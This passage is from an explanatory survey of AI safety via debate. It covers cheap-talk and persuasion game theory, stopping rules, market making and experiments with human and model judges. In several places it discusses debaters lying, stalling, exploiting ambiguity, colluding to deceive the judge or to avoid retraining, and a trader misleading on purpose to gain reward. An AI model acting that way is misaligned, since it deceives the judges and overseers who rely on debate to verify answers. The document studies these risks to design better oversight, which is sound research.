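| The state is above 0.97 (after a 44% chance that talk continues) | 0.98 |

The lottery keeps the sender honest by making "outside" risky. If the state is 0.10, the sender's ideal action is 0.35. Saying "outside" might lead to an action of 0.31, which is very close, or to 0.04. The sender's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal action, so it prefers to get 0.52 for certain.

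The receiver's average squared error falls modestly, from 0.083 to 0.070, and nearly nine tenths of states still produce the same action. An extra round also raises the largest bias at which talk can be informative from 0.25 to 1/√8, or about 0.35.

*Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) studies conversations with still more rounds. In these conversations, each exchange has at most one way to continue, because one of the sender's two messages ends the talk and so does one result of the lottery. For biases up to 1/8, one of Krishna and Morgan's two-round equilibria already does as well as any conversation can. For biases between 1/8 and 1/√8, each additional round improves the best conversation of this kind, and above 1/√8 only babbling is left.

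In the one-message model, parties with closer interests exchange more distinct messages. When a conversation has no deadline, however, the longest conversations are useful at intermediate levels of conflict. Parties who nearly agree can finish in two rounds, and those who disagree strongly have nothing to gain from starting.

Chen and colleagues also find that as the number of rounds grows, the best result with a deadline approaches the best result without one. A late enough deadline therefore removes almost none of the benefit in this model, whereas in the four frogs example any deadline rules out the outcome. Their results cover only one form of the Crawford and Sobel model. They give examples of equilibria outside the class they study, and do not know whether some other long conversation would do better. Aumann and Hart's theorem was little help because it assumes finitely many states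 and actions, and because applying it looked as hard as solving the game directly.

When do extra rounds eventually stop mattering? Krishna (2004), in *Extended Conversations in Sender-Receiver Games*, breaks this into four questions. (R. Vijay Krishna is not the Krishna of Krishna and Morgan.)

- Does the set of possible equilibrium payoffs stop growing after enough rounds?
- Does it make a difference whether an unlimited conversation is certain to end?
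- Are these sets of payoffs simple enough for an algorithm to compute?
- Does an ordinary unlimited conversation exhaust what talk can achieve, so that adding further rounds after it would change nothing?

For games with finitely many states and actions, Krishna proves that extra rounds eventually stop mattering, and that the other answers are also yes, if the game satisfies a geometric condition related to biconvexity. A set of belief-and-payoff points is biconvex if, whenever two of its points have the same belief or the same payoff, the set also contains every point on the line between them. The four end points of the frogs example are already biconvex because no two of them share a belief or a payoff. There are no lines to fill in, yet an unlimited conversation can start from points outside the set. Krishna argues that if one of the answers is no for some game, others are likely to be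 no as well. A designer would have to examine the particular game before assuming that ten rounds are as good as an open-ended exchange.

### When an expert delays its proof

In the models so far, the listener could not check the speaker's claims. In *Long Persuasion Games*, Forges and Koessler (2006) let an expert choose whether and when to prove what it knows during the conversation. The expert knows whether the state is X or Y, which are equally likely, and a decision maker chooses one of five actions. Each cell lists the expert's payoff, then the decision maker's.

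| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 | Action 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State X** | 5, 0 | 3, 4 | 0, 7 | 4, 9 | 2, 10 |
| **State Y** | 1, 10 | 3, 9 | 0, 7 | 5, 4 | 6, 0 |

Talk alone is useless in this game. If the decision maker believed the expert, she would take action 5 in X and action 1 in Y, but the expert would prefer the reverse and so would have a reason to lie. She therefore takes action 3, which gives the expert nothing. Neither longer talk nor a mediator improves this outcome.

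Suppose the expert can send a single message, with or without proof. In one equilibrium, it always proves the state. It gets 2 in X and 1 in Y, and she gets 10. In the equilibrium that is best for the expert, it often keeps quiet. It gets 2 in either state, and she gets 7.5 on average.

A conversation with three stages gives the expert 3 in either state.

1. The expert says "probably X" or "probably Y" without proof, and is right three quarters of the time. After "probably Y", the decision maker takes action 2.
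2. After "probably X", they hold a jointly controlled lottery with even odds.
3. After heads, she takes action 4. After tails, the expert proves the state and she takes the action that is best for her.

The expert gets 3 in both states if it says "Probably Y". If it says "Probably X", it gets 4 or 2 in state X and 5 or 1 in state Y, which averages 3 in either state, so it has no reason to depart from its three-quarters rule. It would get only 2 or 1 by proving the state at the start. After tails, the expert does prove the state, because she would take action 3 if it refused.

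The decision maker gets about 8.3 on average, more than 7.5 but less than the 10 she gets from immediate proof. If she could commit to taking action 3 unless the expert proved the state at once, the expert would do so, since getting 2 or 1 is better than getting nothing. Letting debaters produce checkable evidence whenever they like may therefore give them bargaining power, which an early deadline for evidence would remove.

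### One long conversation or many short ones

A long conversation concerns one question and ends in one decision. Repeating a short conversation with a new question each time is a different game, because the listener can learn after each decision whether the adviser lied and treat the adviser differently next time.

If the parties are patient, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium of the repeated game, including the listener's favourite, in which the adviser always tells the truth and the listener uses it entirely for her own benefit. She sustains this equilibrium by threatening to ignore the adviser forever after a single lie. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, doubt that she would carry out the threat, because both parties would be better off forgetting the lie and talking again.

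They therefore require that the parties never reach a point where both would rather switch to another part of their own agreement. The listener's favourite outcome fails this test. A punishment must make the adviser worse off, and the listener will carry it out only if it doesn't make her worse off too. But her favourite outcome already gives her the best possible result in every state, so any change makes her worse off. Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that outcomes close to her favourite also fail.

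Compromises can pass the test. Suppose the state is 0.5 and the adviser would like the action to be 0.75. The adviser might report 0.5 truthfully and the listener might choose 0.6. Or the adviser might report 0.6 and the listener might act as if she believed it, knowing it was exaggerated. If the adviser breaks the agreement, the listener can punish it by responding less generously to its reports for a time, at no loss to herself.

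The repeated game seems the closer model of training an AI debater, because training involves many questions in succession, but in that game the listener eventually finds out the truth. Kivinen and Kuzmics first assume that each party can observe the other's whole strategy after every round, then argue that observing the state, the message and the action would be enough. Debate is meant for questions whose answers people cannot check, even afterwards, so nobody will know when to punish unless a developer audits some of the answers.

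### Why the gains depend on shared interests

In each of these examples, the two parties' interests partly align. The adviser and the user both prefer the right fix to the wrong one when the choice is between A and C, and the biased sender and the receiver both want the receiver's action to rise with the state. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* that when the parties' interests are exactly opposed, every cheap-talk equilibrium gives both the same payoffs as babbling. The argument does not depend on the number of rounds. The listener can ignore everything she hears, so she gets at least her babbling payoff. The speaker can talk as if it knew nothing, so the listener gets at most that payoff. Because the game is zero-sum, this also fixes the speaker's payoff.

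If there are only two verdicts and a debater wants the same one whatever the truth, talk is useless, as it was for the lone debater who always wanted a "yes". This is true even though the debater's interests are not completely opposed to the judge's, since it doesn't mind her verdict being correct.

The same kind of speaker can be informative when there are more than two possible decisions. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who wants the customer to buy either one. The seller truthfully says which is better, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. He questions how robust such equilibria are, because the seller is indifferent between the two messages, so a slight preference for selling one good could determine which message the seller sends.

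Two debaters with zero-sum rewards have no such common ground with each other. In a debate with a fixed end, the minimax theorem implies that after any given transcript, every equilibrium of the remaining rounds gives Pro the same chance of winning. A jointly controlled lottery between two of those equilibria would not change either debater's expected payoff, so the debaters cannot use it to reach the kind of compromise that kept the adviser honest.

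## What happens when opposed debaters can always reply?

The lack of a deadline changes what debaters say even when their interests are exactly opposed and a long conversation cannot lead them to a compromise. Each must consider how the other could reply, because neither can be sure of speaking last. In *Long information design*, Koessler, Laclau and colleagues (2022) work out the consequences for evidence that a judge can check.

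### Disclosing evidence until neither side wants to add more

In this model, two parties with opposite preferences try to influence a decision maker, and each controls the evidence about one fact. At every stage, each party either runs a test of its own fact or stays silent, and everyone sees the results. The exchange ends the first time both stay silent, and the decision maker then acts on her beliefs. As in Bayesian persuasion, the parties choose tests without knowing the results in advance.

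A party with no opponent can use a test to replace the decision maker's current belief with one of several possible later beliefs, which average out to the current one. On a graph of the party's payoff against her belief, the party can therefore reach any point on a straight line between two points of the curve. The highest such line at each belief shows the best payoff that evidence can achieve, and these best payoffs form a curve called the concavification of the payoff. For the prosecutor whose judge convicts at 50 per cent, the payoff is 0 below 50 per cent and 1 from there on. The line from 0 at a belief of zero to 1 at a belief of 50 per cent has a height of 0.6 at the prior of 30 per cent, which is his conviction rate. An opponent who wants the payoff to be low looks for the lowest line instead, which gives the convexification.

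If each party speaks once, the calculation starts with the last speaker. When the second party speaks last, one convexifies the payoff over beliefs about the second fact, then concavifies the result over beliefs about the first. When the first party speaks last, one concavifies first and then convexifies.

The paper's simplest example involves two opposed lobbyists and a journalist, who covers a lobbyist's case only if that lobbyist has disclosed the facts about it. Each lobbyist can disclose everything or nothing. The first gets 1 if exactly one of them has disclosed by the end and 0 if both or neither have, while the second wants the opposite.

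| Format | First lobbyist's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| The first lobbyist speaks last | 1 |
| Both decide once, simultaneously | 0.5 |
| The second lobbyist speaks last | 0 |
| No deadline | 0 |

The first lobbyist wins by doing the opposite of what the second did, and the second wins by copying the first, so whoever speaks last wins. Without a deadline, the second lobbyist waits and discloses only if the first does, since the first cannot take its disclosure back.

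For the general case, let *u* be the first party's payoff if the exchange stopped at the current beliefs, and *v* its expected payoff if both parties play as well as they can from there. Koessler and colleagues show that the following condition determines *v*:

*v* = cav₁ min(*u*, *v*) = vex₂ max(*u*, *v*).

Here cav₁ stands for concavification over beliefs about the first party's fact, and vex₂ for convexification over beliefs about the second party's. This *v* is the Mertens–Zamir value, named after the game theorists who introduced it in 1971 for repeated games. If *u* is at least *v*, the first party is content for the exchange to stop and stays silent. If *u* is below *v*, it runs a test that leaves *v* unchanged on average and can lead only to beliefs at which *u* is at least *v*. The second party does the reverse. Each can guarantee *v* in this way, whatever the other does. The value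 always lies between the values of the two formats in which one party has the last word, though in the lobbyists' case it equals the lower one.

### How long the exchange lasts

If the parties can design any test, there is an equilibrium in which disclosure ends after one stage. The party that would do worse than *v* if the exchange stopped runs a single test that makes *u* equal *v* whatever the result. Neither party then gains by adding anything.

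Restrictions on the available tests can make the exchange much longer. In another of the paper's examples, the decision maker's belief about each fact can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The first party wins if both beliefs are above 1/2 or both are below it, and the second wins if one is above and the other below. If both beliefs start at 2/3, the first party is ahead at the start.

1. The second party tests its fact. Half the time, the belief rises to 1. The fact is then settled, the second party has nothing left to try, and the first party wins.
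2. Otherwise, the belief falls to one third and the second party takes the lead.
3. The first party now tests its own fact, with the same odds of settling it or regaining the lead.

The exchange ends with probability one half at each stage, so it almost certainly ends, but its length has no upper limit. The party in the lead wins two thirds of the time. It would win three quarters of the time if it were certain to speak last, and half the time if its opponent were. Either party could run all its own tests at once, so the length of the exchange comes entirely from each party wanting to react to the other's results. Similar restrictions on tests are common, since many real tests have fixed error rates or return only a pass or a fail.

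### Two sellers and a buyer

A longer exchange does not necessarily leave the decision maker better informed. In the paper's main application, two sellers each offer a product that may or may not suit a buyer, and each can run public demonstrations of it. The buyer chooses the product that seems more likely to suit her. Suppose one product, the favourite, has a 50 per cent chance of suiting her and the other, the underdog, has a 20 per cent chance. The paper's formulas give the following results.

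| Format | Chance that the buyer ends up with a suitable product |
|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 50% |
| No deadline | 50% |
| The underdog goes last | 50% |
| Both go once, simultaneously | 57% |
| The favourite goes last | 60% |
| Full information | 60% |

Without a deadline, the underdog chooses a demonstration that either raises the chance that its product is suitable to exactly 50 per cent or reveals that it is unsuitable. It doesn't aim higher, because the favourite would respond with a demonstration of its own. The buyer is then either indifferent between the products or buys the favourite's, as she would have done anyway, so she gains nothing from the information.

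When the favourite goes last, it has a good chance of overtaking the underdog unless the buyer is already certain that the underdog's product suits her, so the underdog does best to reveal everything about its own product. If both products have more than about a 29 per cent chance of suiting the buyer, she gets the full benefit whichever seller goes last. But a deadline never makes her worse off in this application, and Koessler and colleagues conclude that she does best to let the favourite go last.

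Another remedy would be to hide test results from the sellers until the exchange ends. If each seller sees which tests the other has chosen but not the results, all formats become equivalent to a single simultaneous round. The buyer would then get a suitable product 57 per cent of the time, even without a deadline.

### When the format makes no difference

The sellers control evidence about different products, whereas debaters usually argue about the same facts. Koessler and colleagues find that if both parties can reveal everything about the same facts, full disclosure is an equilibrium in every format and the value is always the same. This agrees with the case of the prosecutor and the defence lawyer, where either side would exploit any remaining doubt. The order of speaking and the deadline start to matter when each debater has access to different evidence, or when neither can show all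 of it.

A random end makes little difference if it is unlikely to come soon. Suppose the exchange continues after each stage with a fixed probability. As this probability approaches one, the value approaches the Mertens–Zamir value. In the lobbyists' case, if both decide simultaneously at each stage, the first lobbyist's expected payoff is 0.5 when the exchange always stops after one stage. It falls to 0.38 when the chance of continuing is 50 per cent, 0.10 when it is 90 per cent, and 0.01 when it is 99 per cent.

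Like other results on Bayesian persuasion, these carry over to AI debate only in part. The parties in the model have no private knowledge when they choose their tests, so their choices reveal nothing, and they cannot lie about the results. An AI debater may already know the answer, so its choice of evidence can reveal information, and much of what it says will be argument that nobody can verify.

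### What a known end provides

Koessler and colleagues' model doesn't need a deadline because the decision maker's current beliefs summarize everything that matters for the rest of the exchange. A debate in ordinary language rarely has such a summary, because its future depends on exactly what the debaters have claimed, and the list of claims keeps growing.

When a debate has a known end, the analyst can work out the best last statement, then the best statement before it, and so on back to the opening. Without a last statement, she needs a condition that the value must satisfy at every point, like the one for *v*, and a proof that some function satisfies it.

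The designer also can no longer choose who speaks last, and so cannot give the last turn to the favourite, as a designer would want to in the sellers' case. This stops a dishonest debater from saving an objection until nobody can answer it, but it also lets that debater reply to any answer an honest opponent gives.

If debaters can always reply, the judge's work has no limit. Kovařík and Carey assume that their judge has the patience for a fixed number of arguments, and note that a debater may stall to avoid losing. *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (2026) studies formal debates before a judge who has a fixed amount of memory and makes spot checks. A dishonest debater whose inconsistency escaped a spot check could have kept such a debate going forever, but the new protocol prevents this by letting the honest opponent give up the compromised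 round. Whether every such debate can be made to end within a known number of steps remains an open question. Long transcripts also carry another risk because, as Holland and colleagues point out, a correct verdict does not limit what else the transcript conveys.

Finally, the set of possible transcripts becomes infinite. If the number and length of statements are fixed, a judge could in principle announce a verdict for every transcript in advance, as in Glazer and Rubinstein's five-line table, and the minimax theorem applies. With no limit, she cannot write out such a table, and we need a separate proof that the game has a value. Heckett and Conitzer, whose rules are tables of this kind, leave the question of how to end a debate as early as possible to future work.

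### Arguments that always have an answer

Arguments may not run out the way evidence about a fact does once the fact is settled. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020), Abram Demski uses the term "defeater" for an explanation of what is wrong with an argument, and assumes that every bad argument has one. A defeater is itself an argument, so it may also be bad and have its own defeater. He proposes a debate without a fixed end.

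1. One debater makes a proposal, and the two then reply to each other in turn.
2. After each reply, the judge decides whether it seems to defeat the previous argument, assuming that nothing will defeat the reply. If so, its author gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2.
3. The debate ends at random, or when neither side has more to say.

In Demski's example, the first debater suggests spending 100 dollars on a kitten. The second objects that the owner may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten, and the second concedes. Each debater has gained 1 point and lost 2, so both finish on −1.

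The rewards are deliberately not zero-sum. Let *p* be the probability that the debate ends after a given statement, and suppose that a debater has no honest reply left. It can concede and lose nothing further, or give a false reply that the opponent will defeat if the debate continues. With a penalty of 1, the false reply is worth 1 − (1 − *p*) = *p* on average, so it is always slightly better than conceding. With a penalty of 2, it is worth 1 − 2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, so conceding is better when *p* is below one half.

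The researcher Rohin Shah pointed out a serious weakness in the scheme in a discussion below the post. A debater who exposes a lie gains 1 point, but then loses 2 if the liar finds another convincing lie. If the liar can do this more than half the time, the honest debater does better to concede, and the original lie stands. Under a zero-sum rule, the honest debater would at least have a reason to object.

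Shah's more general objection concerns the worst case, in which every statement, true or false, has a convincing answer. Nothing in the game then distinguishes honesty from dishonesty, so no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions can make honesty the only equilibrium. But if chains of false replies always end before the debate does, the honest debater gets the last word and honesty is the only equilibrium, even with zero-sum rewards. Demski conceded that his case for giving up zero-sum rewards needed assumptions under which debate "looks pretty doomed overall". He still thought that convincing answers might be harder to find for true claims than for false ones, in which case training could lead to honesty even though the equilibrium analysis does not guarantee it.

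A simple model shows how much depends on whether false replies run out. An honest debater speaks first and can answer anything. Each time, the liar finds a convincing reply with probability *s*, and otherwise has to concede. The debate also ends at random with probability *p* after each statement, and the judge sides with whoever made the last one. The liar then wins with probability

*s**p*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *s*(1 − *p*)²).

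| Chance that the liar finds a reply, *s* | Liar wins if *p* is 10% | Liar wins if *p* is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8% | 1% |
| 90% | 30% | 8% |
| 100% | 47% | 50% |

Longer debates help the judge a great deal when the liar sometimes runs out of replies, even if only one time in ten. If the liar always has a reply, the verdict is close to chance however long the debate lasts.

A debater can also prolong an argument with only a few claims by reasoning in a circle. It might say that a test log is accurate because an auditor approved it, and that the auditor is reliable because the log confirms her findings. An opponent can easily expose this circle, but could not show the judge a circle longer than the transcript the judge is willing to read.

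### Choosing a stopping rule

A designer who doesn't want a known last round can choose among several ways of ending a debate.

| The debate ends when | Who can influence the moment | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Both debaters are silent | Either debater, by adding something | None |
| The judge has heard enough | The judge, and debaters who can predict her | The judge's patience |
| A random draw says so | Nobody | None, but the average is known |
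| The judge's belief has settled | Debaters, through what they say and when | None without a separate cap |

In Koessler and colleagues' main model, the debate ends when both sides are silent. This rule works there partly because the decision maker is Bayesian, and a Bayesian's beliefs cannot swing back and forth for ever, unlike those of a person who is always persuaded by the latest reply. The rule also needs a result for debates that never end. If an unfinished debate counts as a draw, a losing debater will stall. Counting it as a loss for both would remove that incentive, but Vojtěch Kovařík, in a passage that Demski quotes, shows that it could also deter a debater from pointing out a real flaw. Suppose that pointing out a fatal flaw that is hard to explain would raise a debater's chance of winning by 5 per cent but carry a 10 per cent risk of confusing the judge. The debater would speak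 up if confusion meant a draw, but keep quiet if it meant that both lost.

Letting the judge decide when to stop saves her time, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes debates that used this rule. But she may stop at a moment that suits one side. In the earlier example, Pro had six weaker pieces of evidence and Con had a single strong one. A judge who stopped as soon as she was 80 per cent sure of either answer would rule for Con after one round, although the evidence as a whole favours Pro.

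Statistical stopping rules have the same limitation. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) takes a classic test that stops collecting data once the evidence passes a threshold and applies it to groups of AI models that discuss a question until they agree. The test is meant to save computation on easy questions and does not itself improve the answers. The guarantees of such tests assume that the data arrive independently, but opposed debaters choose what to present and when.

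A random draw prevents anybody from timing an argument for the end, but it makes the workload unpredictable. If a debate has a 90 per cent chance of continuing after each round, it lasts ten rounds on average, but about one debate in 200 lasts more than 50. Ending debates sooner would reduce the reading, but more lies would go unanswered, as the table of liars' chances shows.

### Stopping when the judge's belief settles

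Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) replaces the two debaters with a forecaster and a trader.

1. The forecaster predicts what the judge will think at the end of the procedure.
2. The trader makes an argument that is meant to move the judge as far as possible from that prediction.
3. The forecaster sees the argument and makes a new prediction. The two repeat these steps until the predictions stop changing.

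After training, the user keeps the forecaster and discards the trader. The name comes from prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the price of a bet reflects how likely the event seems. If traders could change the event itself, they would profit by taking an action that moved its probability away from the current price. A stable price would therefore already account for every such action. Similarly, a stable forecast should match what the judge would think after hearing every relevant argument, even if nobody has made them all.

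The trader must care only about the effect of its current argument. Hubinger warns that a trader that planned ahead might release its information in small pieces to collect more reward, or mislead on purpose. While the forecaster is still learning to anticipate such moves, a trader that pushes the forecast from 50 per cent down to 10 and then up to 90 moves it 120 points in total, whereas going straight to 90 moves it only 40. Ordinary debate requires only that debaters ignore future debates, but Hubinger expects the stricter condition to be easier to check, because any sign of planning would violate it.

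The judge's belief may settle on a wrong answer if false arguments convince her more than true ones. The rule can also end the debate too soon. For example, when the question is whether an odd number of switches are on, the judge's estimate looks settled at one half from the start, so the debate would end before she learned anything useful.

Market making may also require the judge to read far more than debate does. In a comment on the proposal, Shah gave the example of adding *N* numbers for a judge who can add only two at a time. Debaters can narrow their dispute to one sum in about log *N* steps, whereas the trader has to present about *N* steps. The gap closes if the trader may cite the forecaster's own answers to smaller sums, but only if every chain of such answers ends in a sum the judge can check.

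Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a simple version with 16 language models, each acting as both market maker and trader. The market maker gave its own probability instead of predicting a judge's. The exchange stopped when the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another, or after ten judgments. This rule can stop the exchange while the forecast is still rising steadily, for example from 0.50 to 0.58 to 0.66.

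The gains were modest and uneven. Across the tests, the change in accuracy from the models' first answers ranged from a loss of about 3.5 percentage points to a gain of about 20. Models from the Qwen family gained 6 to 10 points on average, while the GPT and Llama families gained less and lost slightly on one test of moral reasoning. A model might also improve by simply reconsidering its answer several times, and a comparison with first answers cannot separate that effect from the effect of the trader's arguments. Gho and colleagues also assume that both roles act in good faith, so the experiment provides little evidence about a trader trained to mislead.

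### Can debaters collude if the exchange never has to end?

If rewards are not zero-sum, an open-ended exchange can help two parties hide evidence. Koessler and colleagues give an example with the following payoffs, where the first party's payoff is listed first.

| | Second party discloses | Second party is silent |
|---|---|---|
| **First party discloses** | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **First party is silent** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

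With any fixed number of stages, each party does better to disclose at the last one, whatever the other does, so by backward induction both will disclose. Without a last stage, both can stay silent in equilibrium, because if one discloses in the hope of getting 4, the other discloses in reply and both get 1 instead of 3.

The agreement holds because both parties prefer silence to open competition. Debaters in a zero-sum game can't both prefer it. Each can guarantee itself the value of the game, and those two amounts add up to the whole reward, so an agreement that gave one debater more would give the other less than it could get by competing. Repetition doesn't change this, because a series of zero-sum debates is also zero-sum.

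Zero-sum debaters can still settle on the same false answer, but only if neither would win more often by switching to the truth, in which case competing over the answer would not have exposed the lie.

The greater risk is that the debaters' real interests are not exactly opposed. Both might want to avoid retraining, or care about some goal outside the debate. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) lists as a limitation that its debate experiments assume truly adversarial debaters, whereas advanced systems might collaborate to deceive the judge. Demski acknowledges a related problem with his own scoring. If convincing false replies are always available, each debater can gain 1 point by making the other lose 2, and both would be better off if neither objected to anything.

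A designer can also create such a shared interest by accident. Suppose that a debater gets 1 for winning and −1 for losing, that presenting evidence carries a penalty of 0.1 to discourage long transcripts, and that the judge tosses a coin if both debaters present evidence or neither does. Each debater then expects −0.1 if both present evidence and 0 if both stay silent. A debater who alone presented evidence would get 0.9, but in an open-ended debate the other would reply at once, so silence can be an equilibrium. If the designer instead transfers each debater's penalty to its opponent, the game stays zero-sum. Each debater then expects 0 whether both present evidence or neither does, so they gain nothing by agreeing to stay silent.

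## Do experiments with human and AI judges bear the models out?

The value of a longer debate depends on how often liars run out of convincing replies, which only experiments can show. Experiments so far suggest that an opponent helps most when the judge cannot see the evidence herself, and when the opponent knows more than she does. They show much less about whether a debate's length matters.

### Tactics that beat the honest debater

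In the physics debates that Barnes and colleagues ran in 2019, one person defended the right answer and another defended a wrong one. A typical problem asked what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide. Free-text debates fell short of this goal because dishonest debaters dodged questions, framed problems misleadingly and exploited ambiguous wording, so the researchers changed the rules to counter these tactics.

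Under the revised rules, each debater supports its position with two to four short claims, then objects to parts of the other's argument. A debater can concede an objection or stake the debate on it. Each later round takes up one disputed objection from the round before, until no dispute is left or the debate reaches a maximum depth. The judge decides the debate on that last, narrow question.

One example of the ambiguity problem is a debater's argument that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement does increase if "the iceberg" means only the ice, but that increase doesn't make the water spill over. The water would spill over if the ice and air together displaced more, but their displacement hasn't changed. The debater used whichever meaning suited the step under attack, and the opponent had only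 250 characters to explain the switch. Cross-examination was meant to expose such switches.

Models of verifiable evidence assume that a statement has a definite meaning that the judge can check, but an ambiguous claim has no definite meaning until someone clarifies it. Barnes and colleagues show that these tactics can succeed, but not how often, because they report no accuracy figures and looked for questions on which debate failed.

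### Two experts and a story the judge cannot read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) measured how accurately judges answered questions about science fiction stories they had not read. Two debaters had read the story, and one defended the right answer while the other defended a tempting wrong one. Each turn allowed a debater 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations that the software marked as genuine. The quotations were verifiable evidence, while the rest was argument that the judge could not check directly.

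The debaters wrote their opening statements simultaneously, then took turns. After each round, the judge had to say how likely each answer was, could ask questions, and chose whether to continue. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single adviser defended one answer, which was wrong half the time. The adviser had twice as much space per turn as a debater, so the judge could read as much per round as in a debate.

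The 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debating team. Some sessions used GPT-4 in place of the human experts, but all the judges were people.

| Who argued | Sessions | Judges' accuracy | Average rounds | Judges' average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human debaters | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| One human adviser | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| Two GPT-4 debaters | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
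| One GPT-4 adviser | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

The score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who stopped at once and gave each answer 50 per cent would have scored −1, and judges did better than that only in the debates between people.

A second human expert raised accuracy by ten percentage points, a difference that chance alone would produce about 4 per cent of the time. With GPT-4 there was no detectable difference, partly because it was unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right 87 per cent of the time when the GPT-4 adviser defended the wrong answer and 74 per cent when it defended the right one. By contrast, human advisers who defended the wrong answer fooled their judges 40 per cent of the time.

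The mistakes fit the theory of disclosure, in which an opponent shows the judge whatever the other side leaves out. When only one person advised the judge, 52 per cent of the wrong verdicts came after the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In debates, the opponent could quote that evidence, but in 46 per cent of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the honest debater had not used an important piece of evidence. These percentages come from only about 25 wrong verdicts in each condition.

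Judges also did better in debates despite seeing less evidence. Human debates revealed 3.5 per cent of the story on average, while human advisers revealed 5.8 per cent. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters need fewer quotations because a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent could have refuted it and did not. In signalling terms, the lack of a refutation is evidence for the claim, because false claims are more likely to be refuted.

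The exposure model requires the honest side to win half of debates for honesty to be rewarded on average, and the honest side won far more than that. But the researchers caution that the dishonest debaters may not have found their best strategies. An AI system trained on millions of debates might find them.

### Does the chance of another round deter lying?

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns about similar stories did not help judges. Michael and colleagues think the difference from their own results may be partly due to how the debates ended. In their experiment, the judge could always ask for another round, so a liar could never be sure of having the last word.

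Under the scoring rule used for the debaters, the threat of a reply can deter lying even if a reply is fairly unlikely. Each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for its answer. Suppose the judge starts at 50 per cent, and a lie raises this to 95 per cent if it survives but lowers it to 5 per cent if the opponent exposes it. The liar gains 0.93 or loses 3.32, so lying lowers its expected score if the chance of exposure is above about 22 per cent. If the opponent refutes four out of five lies when it gets the chance, a roughly 27 per cent chance of another round is enough to deter lying.

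However, a judge is most likely to stop when she feels convinced, not at random, and a successful lie convinces her. In 25 per cent of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the judge had stopped after a single round, and in another 8 per cent she had stopped immediately after changing her mind. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at least one more round in both situations, which would guarantee a reply to whatever had just persuaded them.

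The experiment doesn't test the argument directly, because every debate in it had no fixed end. The comparison with Parrish and colleagues is also a weak test, because their judges could skim the story for 90 seconds but could not question the debaters. Either difference might explain why debate didn't help in their study.

The argument is consistent with Koessler and colleagues' example of the two sellers, in which the buyer learned less when there was no deadline. Those sellers could withhold their results but not lie about them, whereas Michael and colleagues' debaters can make false statements, which the chance of a response makes riskier. An open-ended debate could therefore contain both fewer lies and less evidence than one with a deadline.

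Withholding information may matter less here than it did with the sellers, because both debaters had read the whole story and each could quote what the other left out. The limit on quotations still forced them to choose what to show first. The researchers' review of mistakes doesn't distinguish cases where an honest debater overlooked a passage from cases where the debater was saving it for a later round, but the debate ended first.

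In a pilot, Michael and colleagues also tried a different rule for ending debates, letting the debaters take turns until both agreed to stop. Koessler and colleagues' model uses nearly the same rule. In the pilot, these debates often ended too early because honest debaters overestimated how convincing they had been. Other debaters let their opponents draw them into repeating the same arguments. In the model, both sides always know what the decision maker believes, so neither can overestimate how convincing it has been. In the main experiment, the judge told the debaters her probabilities after every round, which brought that setup closer to the model.

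### Does a critic help a judge who can see the problem?

Hiding the story gives debate an advantage, because the opponent can show the judge passages she would not otherwise see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts two 2024 studies that suggested how much this matters. Khan and colleagues found that debates between language models helped judges when the text was hidden. Kenton and colleagues found weak or no effects when the judges were weaker models than the debaters but could see the same information.

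In an experiment published in May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested debate on 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers that a computer can check. One AI model, the proposer, wrote an answer to each problem and argued for it. A second copy of the same model acted as the critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model, which saw both the problem and the proposed answer, then judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued without a critic.

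When most answers were right, a judge could have achieved high accuracy by approving everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones.

| Debaters | Judge | Problems | Change in score from adding a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
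| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The first three gains are statistically significant, though the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The last two changes could easily be due to chance.

These results fit the exposure model well, because a lie is exposed only if the opponent finds the flaw and the judge accepts the objection. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. In the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge worked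 through the problem itself 82 per cent of the time without a critic, but only 31 per cent of the time with one.

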